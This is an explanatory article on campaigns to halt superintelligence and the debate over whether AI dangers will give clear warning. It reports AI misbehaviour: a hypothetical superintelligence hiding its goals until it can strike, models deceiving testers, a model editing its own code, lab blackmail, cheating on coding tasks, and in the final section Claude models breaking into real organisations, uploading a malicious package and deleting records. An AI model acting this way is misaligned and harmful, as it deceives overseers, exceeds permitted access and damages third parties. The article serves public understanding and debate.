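# Campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence before its dangers are demonstrated

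## What the campaigns ask for and who runs them

The campaign for an international halt to superintelligence wants governments to stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) before it produces systems far more capable than people. Three non-profit organisations do much of the campaigning: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the United States, ControlAI in Britain and the United States, and PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands and now has groups in more than a dozen countries. They want governments to stop development now, by treaty and by law, rather than wait for an accident or a test result that proves the danger, because they expect no clear warning before such a system is beyond control.

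MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's fullest short statement of its case, makes the demand most bluntly. It says that progress towards superintelligence must halt everywhere until someone knows how to make it safe, and that a "wait and see" approach is "probably not survivable". MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% if governments take no aggressive action soon. Others who share the worry give lower figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has said 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another. A person can support a halt without accepting MIRI's figure, since even a 10% chance of extinction may seem too great a risk to take for getting the technology sooner.

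### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. Developers first train the network on huge quantities of text to predict each next fragment. An algorithm measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this until the predictions are good. Further training shapes how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people rate answers, and the algorithm adjusts the network to give answers that raters would score highly. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer, and campaigners who want a legal limit on training usually state it in that unit.

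Nobody writes an AI system's behaviour by hand. MIRI says developers "grow" their systems rather than design them. MIRI is an advocate, but people who build the technology have said similar things. Hinton told an American television interviewer that people had designed the learning algorithm, but said of the networks it produces that "we don't really understand exactly how they do those things". Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's research into the inner workings of networks, said in 2024 that it was ridiculous to treat progress in that field as a sign that researchers were on top of the problem.

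Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all cognitive tasks. MIRI defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially more capable than humans at all of them. It expects AGI to lead quickly to ASI, partly because developers can add computing power to a machine far more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. It also doubts that "human level" will be a distinct stage, since it expects AI on the way there to be much better than people at some things and much worse at others. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* instead defines superintelligence by power, as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A program that beat every human at every mental task, but ran on an isolated machine that nobody used, would be superintelligent by MIRI's definition and arguably not by ControlAI's.

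Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. MIRI divides the problem into outer alignment, which is choosing the right goal to train for, and inner alignment, which is getting that goal into the system. Outer alignment fails when the chosen goal omits something people care about. MIRI considers inner alignment harder because training acts only on what a model does, and a model can behave well in training without having the goal its developers had in mind. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes but produced creatures that crave sugar and fat. Cravings that once led people to good food now lead them to junk food.

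That is an analogy, not a finding about any existing model, and MIRI acknowledges that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. But OpenAI has conceded part of the point. In July 2023 it wrote that its current techniques "will not scale to superintelligence" and set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence, which it disbanded ten months later.

A halt is any enforced stop to frontier AI's progress towards superintelligence. A pause is a halt that its supporters present as temporary, lasting until certain safety conditions are met. A prohibition is a legal ban on developing superintelligence, whether or not lawmakers can later lift it.

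Whether a group calls for a pause or a ban is a poor guide to how long it expects to wait. PauseAI (2024) proposes a pause on training general models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It adds that alignment may prove unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. MIRI wants a worldwide ban, yet its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the institute would consider it "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Pauses and bans differ more sharply in what they stop. A pause on frontier training blocks the next general-purpose model, and the leading developers have long since passed the threshold PauseAI set in 2024. A prohibition on superintelligence leaves lesser models legal, unless the law also restricts the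 steps that lead up to it. None of the three organisations objects to all AI. PauseAI expressly exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer.

### The three organisations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, the oldest of the three, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the alignment problem, which it worked on for most of the next two decades. MIRI's *Team* page lists Bourgon as chief executive, Nate Soares as president and Yudkowsky as co-founder and board member. Its main audience today is policymakers and the people who influence them, among whom Bourgon counts AI researchers and the general public. Unlike the other two, MIRI has a long record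 in technical research, and several of its researchers now study how governments could put a halt into practice. As a US charity it faces legal limits on political work, so it cooperates with groups that are freer to lobby.

ControlAI's *About Us* page names Andrea Miotti as founder and chief executive, and describes a non-profit company in Britain with an American arm registered as a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that US law allows to lobby much more than a charity can. ControlAI focuses on lawmakers more than the other two campaigns do. Its staff meet members of parliaments, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that a team of fewer than 15 people had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and its website now puts the number of lawmakers at over 400, in four countries. These are ControlAI's own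 counts, and lawmakers who were briefed do not necessarily support its proposals. ControlAI also drafts bills for lawmakers to introduce, and it hopes to assemble a coalition of countries that treat superintelligence as seriously as they treat nuclear war.

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. Its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, Meindertsma now chairs the board and Maxime Fournes is chief executive of the global body. PauseAI speaks mainly to the general public and recruits volunteers to staff its national groups, protest and write to politicians. Its conditions for restarting development go beyond preventing accidents, because it believes even a safe superintelligence would be too powerful for a single company or country to control.

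PauseAI's national groups set their own strategy and often have their own legal entities. Holly Elmore is the founder and executive director of the American group, PauseAI US (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Da Rui and Fournes describe it as a distinct body with a different leadership and approach. Like PauseAI, it seeks a global treaty, but it also campaigns for federal and state safeguards on frontier AI.

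### From the open letter to the bills of 2026

The present campaigns followed a letter that asked for much less. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories, among them the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. No leading laboratory paused its training.

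Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* magazine that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, under an international agreement with, in Bourgon's words, "actual teeth". The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. PauseAI started in May, two months after the letter. Its later proposal kept GPT-4 as the threshold but replaced the six months with an open-ended condition. Also that May, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners have quoted it ever since, though signing it did not mean endorsing a halt.

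MIRI announced in 2024 that it was making public communication and policy its first priority, ahead of the research it was known for. Stewart (2024) explained in *April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to "hit the brakes" for a very long while. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to do so.

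In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The institute's 2023 letter had sought a delay of a few months in training.

Legislators took up the idea in 2026. In September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British parliament that ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence and commit the government to seeking a global ban. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* noted that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him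 as the first prominent American politician to call for one outright. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator had rules in place. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks as superintelligent, so the ban would also cover AGI.

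Protests grew over the same weeks. On 17 September demonstrators held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside the Dreamforce technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 20 October a nationwide action under the slogan "Freeze AI Now" included a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) described the demands as a freeze on rapid AI development and more thoughtful regulation from Congress, a looser request than any of the three organisations makes.

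### Two neighbouring positions

Many people who take the danger seriously want regulation that begins when tests reveal it. Developers would continue while evaluators check each new model for dangerous abilities, and a trigger, or condition agreed in advance, would set off stronger safeguards or a stop. Some companies adopted voluntary versions called Responsible Scaling Policies. Anthropic, for example, tied one of its higher safety levels to AI that could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown in the real world indefinitely. The argument for this approach is that society avoids the losses from stopping until there is evidence that stopping is necessary. Advocates of an immediate halt reply that the evidence may come too late or not at all, and PauseAI warns against relying fully on evaluations.

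The line between the two camps is somewhat blurred. If governments will not agree to a moratorium, MIRI's fallback is an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down frontier development if they later decide to. A supporter of triggers could want the same machinery. People can also be concerned about superintelligence without supporting a ban. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised them for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

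Complaints about AI's effects on jobs, copyright or energy use concern systems that already exist, and wages, royalties or clean power might settle them. MIRI would still object to a superintelligence that met all these demands. Sobel drew the same distinction in parliament, praising AI's promise for science and medicine before describing superintelligence as a potential "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

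Campaigns to halt superintelligence overlap with campaigns about other effects of AI. Irreplaceable, which organised the October action, lists a nurses' union, climate campaigners and a consumer organisation among its partners on its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page, but not MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI. The page also quotes someone who believes that AI could kill all humans. A separate bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. According to the post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data...*, the bill cites both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, alongside workers' interests and privacy. PauseAI recommends a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, partly to slow progress towards superintelligence.

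## Why advocates expect no clear warning

The demand to stop now depends on the forecast that no clear warning will come in time. Campaigners defend that forecast with three claims that people on both sides often confuse: that no warning event will happen, that one will happen but people will disagree about what it means, and that people will understand a warning but fail to act on it.

Few campaigners believe that nothing alarming will happen. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their answer with "Maybe". They rule out only a warning from a superintelligence itself. Most of the argument, by them and by others, is that warnings would be ambiguous. They and MIRI also doubt that governments would act on a warning they understood. These claims need separate support. Predictions about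 a superintelligence rest on theory because nobody has observed one, but anyone can study how governments have responded to past shocks.

### An AI that can win would not fail in public

MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would see discovery as an obstacle, so it would stay undetected or make itself indispensable until it could strike decisively. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether people would abuse power by how they play a board game when they know they are being watched. It argues that good behaviour in the game proves nothing, since even fairly unintelligent people can hide their intentions until a real chance comes.

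Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to warning shots. A warning from a superintelligence would have to be a failed takeover attempt, and an AI able to kill everyone would not make a mistake clumsy enough to let people switch it off at the last second. Any disaster that people survive to learn from will therefore come from a much weaker system, and they may blame it on something else. If a terrorist used AI to make a devastating bioweapon, AI companies might reply that the real danger is AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had to trick the model past its safeguards, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. They could use either argument to justify going faster. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that this may be too cynical.

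Advocates also do not expect danger to grow in visible proportion to an AI's abilities. They write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not get a tenth of the way to the moon.

The argument is strong for an AI that can win and knows it. It applies much less to systems in between, which might be able to attempt something alarming but be too weak to succeed, or too bad at judging their chances to wait. Some people expect many failures from such systems. Gwern, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, sets out their reasoning before rejecting it. On this view, weak models will try and fail many times before any model is truly capable. The view also relies on the "unilateralist's curse": when many parties can each act alone, the rashest acts first, so every misaligned system in the world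 would have to be patient for nobody to see a failed attempt.

How many warnings to expect thus depends on how long AI spends in that middle range. MIRI expects the time to be short and points to Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between AI weak enough to study and AI too strong to stop. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare the middle range to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a long period of that kind, in which people can watch problems appear and correct them. Neither comparison settles how long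 the period would last, because Go is one narrow game with a clear score and Microsoft is a company made of people.

### Smoke under the door

The best-known argument that warning signs will be ambiguous comes from Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017. He was arguing against researchers who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI was closer. He discussed signs that AGI is near, not signs that an AI is dangerous, but campaigners now apply his argument to both.

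Yudkowsky starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that this happens because people in company do not want to look panicky, so each keeps calm while checking the others, who are doing the same.

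A fire alarm breaks this deadlock, even though, as Yudkowsky points out, it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, which philosophers and economists call common knowledge, so nobody loses face by leaving. Yudkowsky claims that AGI will produce many warning signs but no equivalent of an alarm, because each sign will be open to dispute until the end.

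He argues that people at the front of a field often cannot tell that a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. People further from the leading project know even less. He also argues that researchers judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and that work at the frontier always feels hard, whatever tools they will have in five years.

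An impressive result can also be explained away. When the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about AI, but mostly that a computer could play superb chess without anything like general intelligence. The first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought the Go program AlphaGo was a more meaningful sign because its methods were more general, but he admitted that he could not prove this to someone who disagreed.

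His evidence that confident forecasts lacked substance is partly anecdotal. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. He also cites a survey in which researchers predicted that all occupations would be automated in 121 years under one wording, and all tasks in 44 years under another. Commenters on the essay noted that the group that gave the later date had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer back and so explain part of the gap.

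MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) included the conclusion that people who wait for an alarm will, on average, not act until "after it's essentially over". Yudkowsky went further, writing that there would never be a time before the end when people could treat AGI as imminent without fear of looking foolish.

That prediction has held up poorly in one respect. By 2024 MIRI itself had become more hopeful about government action. In September 2026 Fortune (2026) described a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, as the first AI warning to go truly mainstream. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at above 10% within a decade. People who give such warnings in 2026 face little of the social risk that Yudkowsky described in 2017.

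Yudkowsky allowed that signs might become so blatant very near the end that respectable people would talk of AGI within ten or fifteen years, though he expected others to go on disagreeing. A defender can therefore say that the forecast still holds and the end is close, but almost nothing could refute the forecast on that reading. Concern also became respectable without an accident or test result settling the argument first. The message that broke through was a former employee's warning, spread by a media tour. If people can change their minds in this way, the lack of a fire alarm is a smaller obstacle than the essay claimed, for campaigners and everyone else.

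One commenter in 2017 objected on different grounds, arguing that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. With training, people might therefore respond even to a somewhat arbitrary signal if they had agreed on it beforehand. Supporters of triggers rely on much the same idea.

### "Warning shot" as a conclusion

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can observe that a chatbot threatened a user, but one may conclude that the model has dangerous tendencies and another that it has a minor bug. On this view, people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot haven't said what evidence would convince them.

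The early cases will also look feeble. Gwern's example is Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in 2023, which threatened some of its users. Sydney could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny, much as adults laugh when a small child coldly threatens to kill them. Microsoft patched the behaviour, and the public made memes of it and dismissed similar outbursts from later models. Adults can safely laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up into moral adults, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI.

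Gwern adds that after a near miss, some people conclude that the danger is real and others that it must be small, since nothing happened. Investigators of industrial accidents call the second reaction the normalisation of deviance. Workers get used to a fault that does no harm and carry on until several such faults combine.

His point holds against anyone who waits for a warning without saying what it would be. It is weaker against someone who writes down in advance which observation would change their mind, because they have tied their conclusion to something specific they could observe. Gwern also uses the term narrowly, so that an event that does real harm is a disaster and no longer a warning. Yudkowsky, Soares and Elmore use it for events that kill thousands or more, which are much harder to laugh at.

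Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related process in *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of the supplement. They name it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, and too early. Others rightly dismiss it because the technology of the day does not justify it. By the time the technology does justify it, society has learned to regard that worry as silly.

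Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is consciousness. In decades of science fiction, a machine that said it had feelings had crossed a bright red line. Real chatbots said so when they were imitating human text and, in the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, were probably not conscious. Developers responded by training or instructing their models to treat the question as open. So people met a "dull reddish-brown line" before the red one, and got used to crossing it as it grew redder. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same has happened with deception and with attempts to escape or self-modify. They cite a scientific research model from the Japanese company Sakana AI that tried to edit its own code to give itself more time.

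According to MIRI, the first models to cross a worrying threshold, such as noticing that they are in training and planning to deceive their testers, tend to be bad at the new behavior, and some observers conclude from this that the whole category of behavior is harmless.

The Lemoine effect could be tested, since it predicts that attention falls as similar incidents accumulate. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with incidents from 2025 and earlier. Most of these happened in laboratories or caused no serious harm, and some arguably deserved little attention, so the incidents of 2026 are a harder test.

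### Elmore's hospital patients

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, uses an imagined case to show why both arguments might still hold once people start dying. In it, an AI controls the machines in intensive care units at many hospitals. It decides that the patients' deaths would minimise cost and suffering, and it kills several thousand of them.

The news arrives one hospital at a time. The AI has used different methods in different places, so investigators begin with different leads, and lawyers favor whatever explanation protects their clients. One hospital blames a power cut, and another a faulty software update. Commentators write about the poor state of medical technology. The family of one victim, who held an important position, suspects murder. By the time anyone sees the scale, many people believe it was an accident, or that most of the patients were collateral damage in an assassination.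 An inquiry eventually finds the true cause, but much of the public has moved on. The industry may have suppressed the finding, or people may not believe it. Even if they do, some ask whether doctors should have kept those patients alive at all, and the country argues about end-of-life care. People worry less when something similar happens again, because they have heard it before.

Elmore says many of her fellow AI safety advocates hope that a small disaster will persuade people, a hope she finds both callous and mistaken. She argues that an event serves as a warning only to people who already understand the world in a way that makes it significant. ChatGPT was such an event for her. She knew enough linguistics to be shocked that a machine could hold a conversation, and within months she quit her job in another field and founded PauseAI US. Most people who saw ChatGPT hold a conversation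 did not react that way.

The story shows that confusion is possible, but not how likely it is. Elmore has picked a setting that favours confusion, because patients in intensive care often die anyway and their deaths are spread over many institutions. An AI that disabled a national power grid and left a record of doing so would be harder to misread. Elmore grants that shocks can cut through denial, put a subject on everyone's mind and let people know that others are worried too. But she claims that the benefit will be in proportion to the preparation beforehand. That claim is also a good argument for funding organisations like hers.

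### A warning that everyone understands

MIRI doubts that governments would stop development even if an event made the danger undeniable, mainly for economic reasons. Shutting down frontier AI becomes more expensive as businesses and public services come to depend on it, so the cost of acting may rise as the evidence of danger grows. A cautious company that recognised the danger could stop its own work, but that would not stop a less cautious rival.

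The main historical example Yudkowsky and Soares use in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts already worried about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more lethal. Afterwards, scientists could not agree whether a leak had started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares take no side on that, but they argue that even a remote chance that one had should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, which few researchers perform and which have brought little benefit. Yet in August 2025 the research continued largely unhindered around the world, although the US government was inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that restricting the research had become politically harder than before the pandemic.

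COVID-19 fits the claim about ambiguous warnings better than the claim about understood ones, because experts never agreed on its cause. To support the second claim, Yudkowsky and Soares would need a case in which nearly everyone accepted the cause and governments still did nothing. On the same page, they praise the Federal Aviation Administration, the US air safety regulator, for investigating every crash so thoroughly that fatal accidents occur less than once in twenty million flight hours. In that field, governments respond to disasters very well. Kraus objects to their sweeping statement that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks" and says assessing it would take a whole book.

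Kraus also thinks they underrate how much alarm there will be before superintelligence arrives. Much of their book is a story about an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, when it finishes training. Its developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulations, and when Sable starts a plague, nobody suspects an AI. Kraus finds this implausible because job losses, scams, autonomous weapons and bioterrorism could each make the public demand action well before an AI that strong existed.

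Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a shock can produce drastic action, but they think it favours people who have prepared. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because some officials already wanted to. In the same way, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people inside governments had prepared one. A similar argument came up on the forum LessWrong in summer 2026. In *lc's Shortform*, the pseudonymous poster lc joked that there would be so many warning shots that people would beg OpenAI for no more, and its engineers would promise that this time they had fixed the problem. Another user replied that a warning shot is a social construct, and that unless someone has explained the risk of extinction beforehand, governments will respond to an AI break-in by regulating cybersecurity without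 addressing loss of control.

### What engineers learn from a failure

Even if politicians ignore an accident, engineers might learn from it and make the next version safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the Apollo 1 fire was a useful early disaster because NASA's engineers were already close to a craft that worked. The fire killed three astronauts in their capsule during a launch rehearsal on 27 January 1967. The engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to a silver-plated copper wire. A door had worn away the wire's insulation near a cooling line that tended to leak. Pure oxygen in the cabin fed the fire, and the cabin's pressure kept the crew from opening the hatch. NASA changed the design, and six of the seven crews it later sent to land on the moon succeeded.

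Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers cannot trace a model's unwanted behaviour to its cause, as an engineer might trace a fault to a worn wire, because nobody can read the cause out of the billions of numbers that make up the model. Instead, developers retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. It persisted in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which chatbots had played a part in psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad and never worked out that mercury was poisoning them.

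Barnett and colleagues think this misdescribes how technologies become safe. Cars, aircraft and electricity improved as people used them, saw what went wrong and made changes. Language models have followed the same course. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, they write, models became dramatically better at following instructions as OpenAI released them, observed problems and patched them, without needing to find a master solution to alignment. They have an interest in this argument, since they wrote the essay for their company, Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But the improvement they describe is real, and it shows that developers can substantially reduce a fault without diagnosing it.

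Past success in fixing models cannot show whether the fixes will last. Patching works as long as the developer sees the failure, survives it and can still change the model. MIRI expects all three conditions to fail at about the same time, when a model becomes able to resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on earlier tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. Kraus replies that without a sudden jump in ability, each generation of AI could help developers make the next one safer. This engineering disagreement therefore also depends on how long the middle period lasts.

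### Whether anyone could prove the argument wrong

The most persistent criticism of these claims is that no evidence could count against them. If dangerous AI would show no sign of danger, a year without such signs is no evidence of safety. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who later co-wrote the Mechanize essay, made this criticism in 2024 in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy. In the strategy, MIRI said it was not building demonstrations of frightening AI abilities because the abilities that worry it most cannot be shown until it is too late.

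Barnett put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 20%, and understood MIRI to put it above 80% without a global pause. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe. He argued that a model of the world good enough to justify such confidence should also yield predictions that others could check in the meantime. Yudkowsky has said that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps on the way, which Barnett called a cop-out.

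Several people defended Yudkowsky's principle with examples. Scientists can project the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say exactly when. A person who cannot predict a single move by the chess program Stockfish can still be sure that it will beat them.

Other participants thought the examples proved less. Someone who projects the climate of 2100 nearly always has a projection for 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month. Barnett accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, as when a chemical reaction settles into a stable state, but only where strong theory or long experience identifies the endpoint. He saw neither for AGI. He said the chess example assumes two disputed points, that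 humans and AI are players in a game only one can win and that the AI wants to win.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who shares much of MIRI's worry but is less certain, gave a better reply, arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. MIRI expects AI to grow more capable and then kill everyone, while many optimists expect it to grow more capable without killing everyone. If both theories predict the same events until it is too late to act, neither can be tested against the other before then, and the optimists' theory is no more falsifiable than MIRI's. He called this unfortunate "for us" and said it did not make MIRI's theory any less plausible. Another participant objected that in ordinary usage a single theory can be unfalsifiable by itself, and that Barnett had used the word that way.

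Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes Kokotajlo's point exact. Write D for the theory that AI will end in disaster and E for what people observe:

odds on D after E = odds on D before E × (probability of E if D is true ÷ probability of E if D is false)

If E is another year of mostly well-behaved models, and both theories predicted it equally well, the fraction in brackets equals 1, so someone who started at 90% stays there, as does someone who started at 20%. Years without disaster would then be no evidence for or against MIRI's 90% estimate, and MIRI would have to justify it entirely by its theory of how training shapes an AI's goals.

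The two sides may, however, make different predictions. In their 2025 essay, Barnett and his co-authors argue that if AI systems had alien goals, their millions of daily users should sometimes catch one plotting against humanity, and they rarely if ever do. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their supplement that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because developers trained the models until they displayed it. But they also count misbehaviour, such as blackmail in a laboratory test and cheating on coding tasks, as support for their theory. Barnett and his co-authors object that blackmail and cheating are very human faults, and that one could dismiss any kindness this way, even a colleague's home-made cookies, since they might contain poison.

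Treating good and bad behaviour differently as evidence is not necessarily a mistake. When developers train hard for good behaviour, a lapse is stronger evidence than a success, but both are informative. If lapses became steadily rarer as models grew stronger, including in situations unlike those in training, Yudkowsky and Soares ought to lower their estimate, but they do not say by how much. One sympathetic participant in the 2024 discussion did make a prediction that could be proved wrong before any catastrophe, which was that researchers would continue to have no clear theory of alignment.

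The charge of unfalsifiability is therefore fair against only one of the three claims, that a superintelligence would give no warning, because nobody can check that safely. Anyone can check the other two while AI is still weak enough that people survive the incidents it causes, by observing whether people agree on what an alarming incident means and whether governments act once people agree.

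## Whether recent AI incidents worked as warnings

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies that built them, and one researcher's warning about extinction drew more than 100 million views. These events are a first real test of the claims that people will misread warnings or fail to act on them.

Supporters of an immediate halt proposed a way of judging such events the same year. They count a warning shot as successful only if it leads to effective action against the risk of extinction, and they list eight conditions for success:

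- Likely. The event is plausible, given what people know today.
- Timely. It comes while governments can still prevent the catastrophe.
- Visceral. People notice it and it makes an impression on them.
- Sudden. It happens quickly enough for society to experience it as one moment, before people can get used to it in small steps.
- Unexpected. It surprises people enough to make them re-examine what they believe.
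- Attributed to AI. People think AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Backlash. It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more of it.
- Ready response. A workable policy already exists, and its advocates are in a position to promote it.

The last condition depends more on what advocates have prepared than on the event, so the group left it out when applying the list to three kinds of imagined disaster.

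### Pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people probably couldn't attribute it to AI. Scientists might never agree on its origin, as with COVID-19, and a virus designed with AI might look no different from a natural one. The company whose model had helped could search its records, but it might have deleted them or prefer to keep quiet, and a careful attacker would avoid any service that monitored its users. A backlash against AI is also doubtful, because governments would turn to AI to fight the outbreak and prepare for the next one. A severe pandemic might also overwhelm governments while AI companies carried on.

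Military uses of AI fall short as warnings most clearly because they have not caused a backlash. The US armed forces have used the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI to find targets, for several years. The public was never shocked because the change was gradual and much of it is secret, and commanders who gain an advantage from AI want more of it. Armed robots on the streets of a rich democracy would shock people far more. But people might blame the police or the manufacturer and overlook frontier AI, and Ukraine already presents its ground robots as a way to spare soldiers' lives. Much better drone software might alarm generals, but they would probably respond by investing in it.

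Cyberattacks on infrastructure make better warnings. They are likely, and investigators can often tell that an AI agent took part. They can be visceral, as in 2021, when a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the south-eastern United States. They are less sudden and surprising, because such attacks have happened for years. Their main weakness is again backlash, since companies and governments will say they need AI to defend themselves. People might stop accepting that argument if the disruption went on long enough.

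The group concluded that it is quite plausible that no warning shot will produce an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. Its grades are rough judgements, and its definition of success favours its conclusion. For example, an accident that led engineers to find and repair a dangerous fault would not meet the backlash condition.

The list may also overstate the chance of failure over many events. Suppose an event had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the others. It would meet all eight only about 17% of the time (0.8^8). Across ten independent events of this kind, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is about 84%. Real events are not independent, because the same public and governments respond to each and may grow tired of alarms. The group also accepts that effective rules might come in many small steps instead of after one shock.

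### Claude's four break-ins

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models, and it disclosed a fourth in September. It found the first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In each case, a model was taking a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but the outside company that built the exercise had mistakenly left the connection open, and the models attacked real organisations.

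In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

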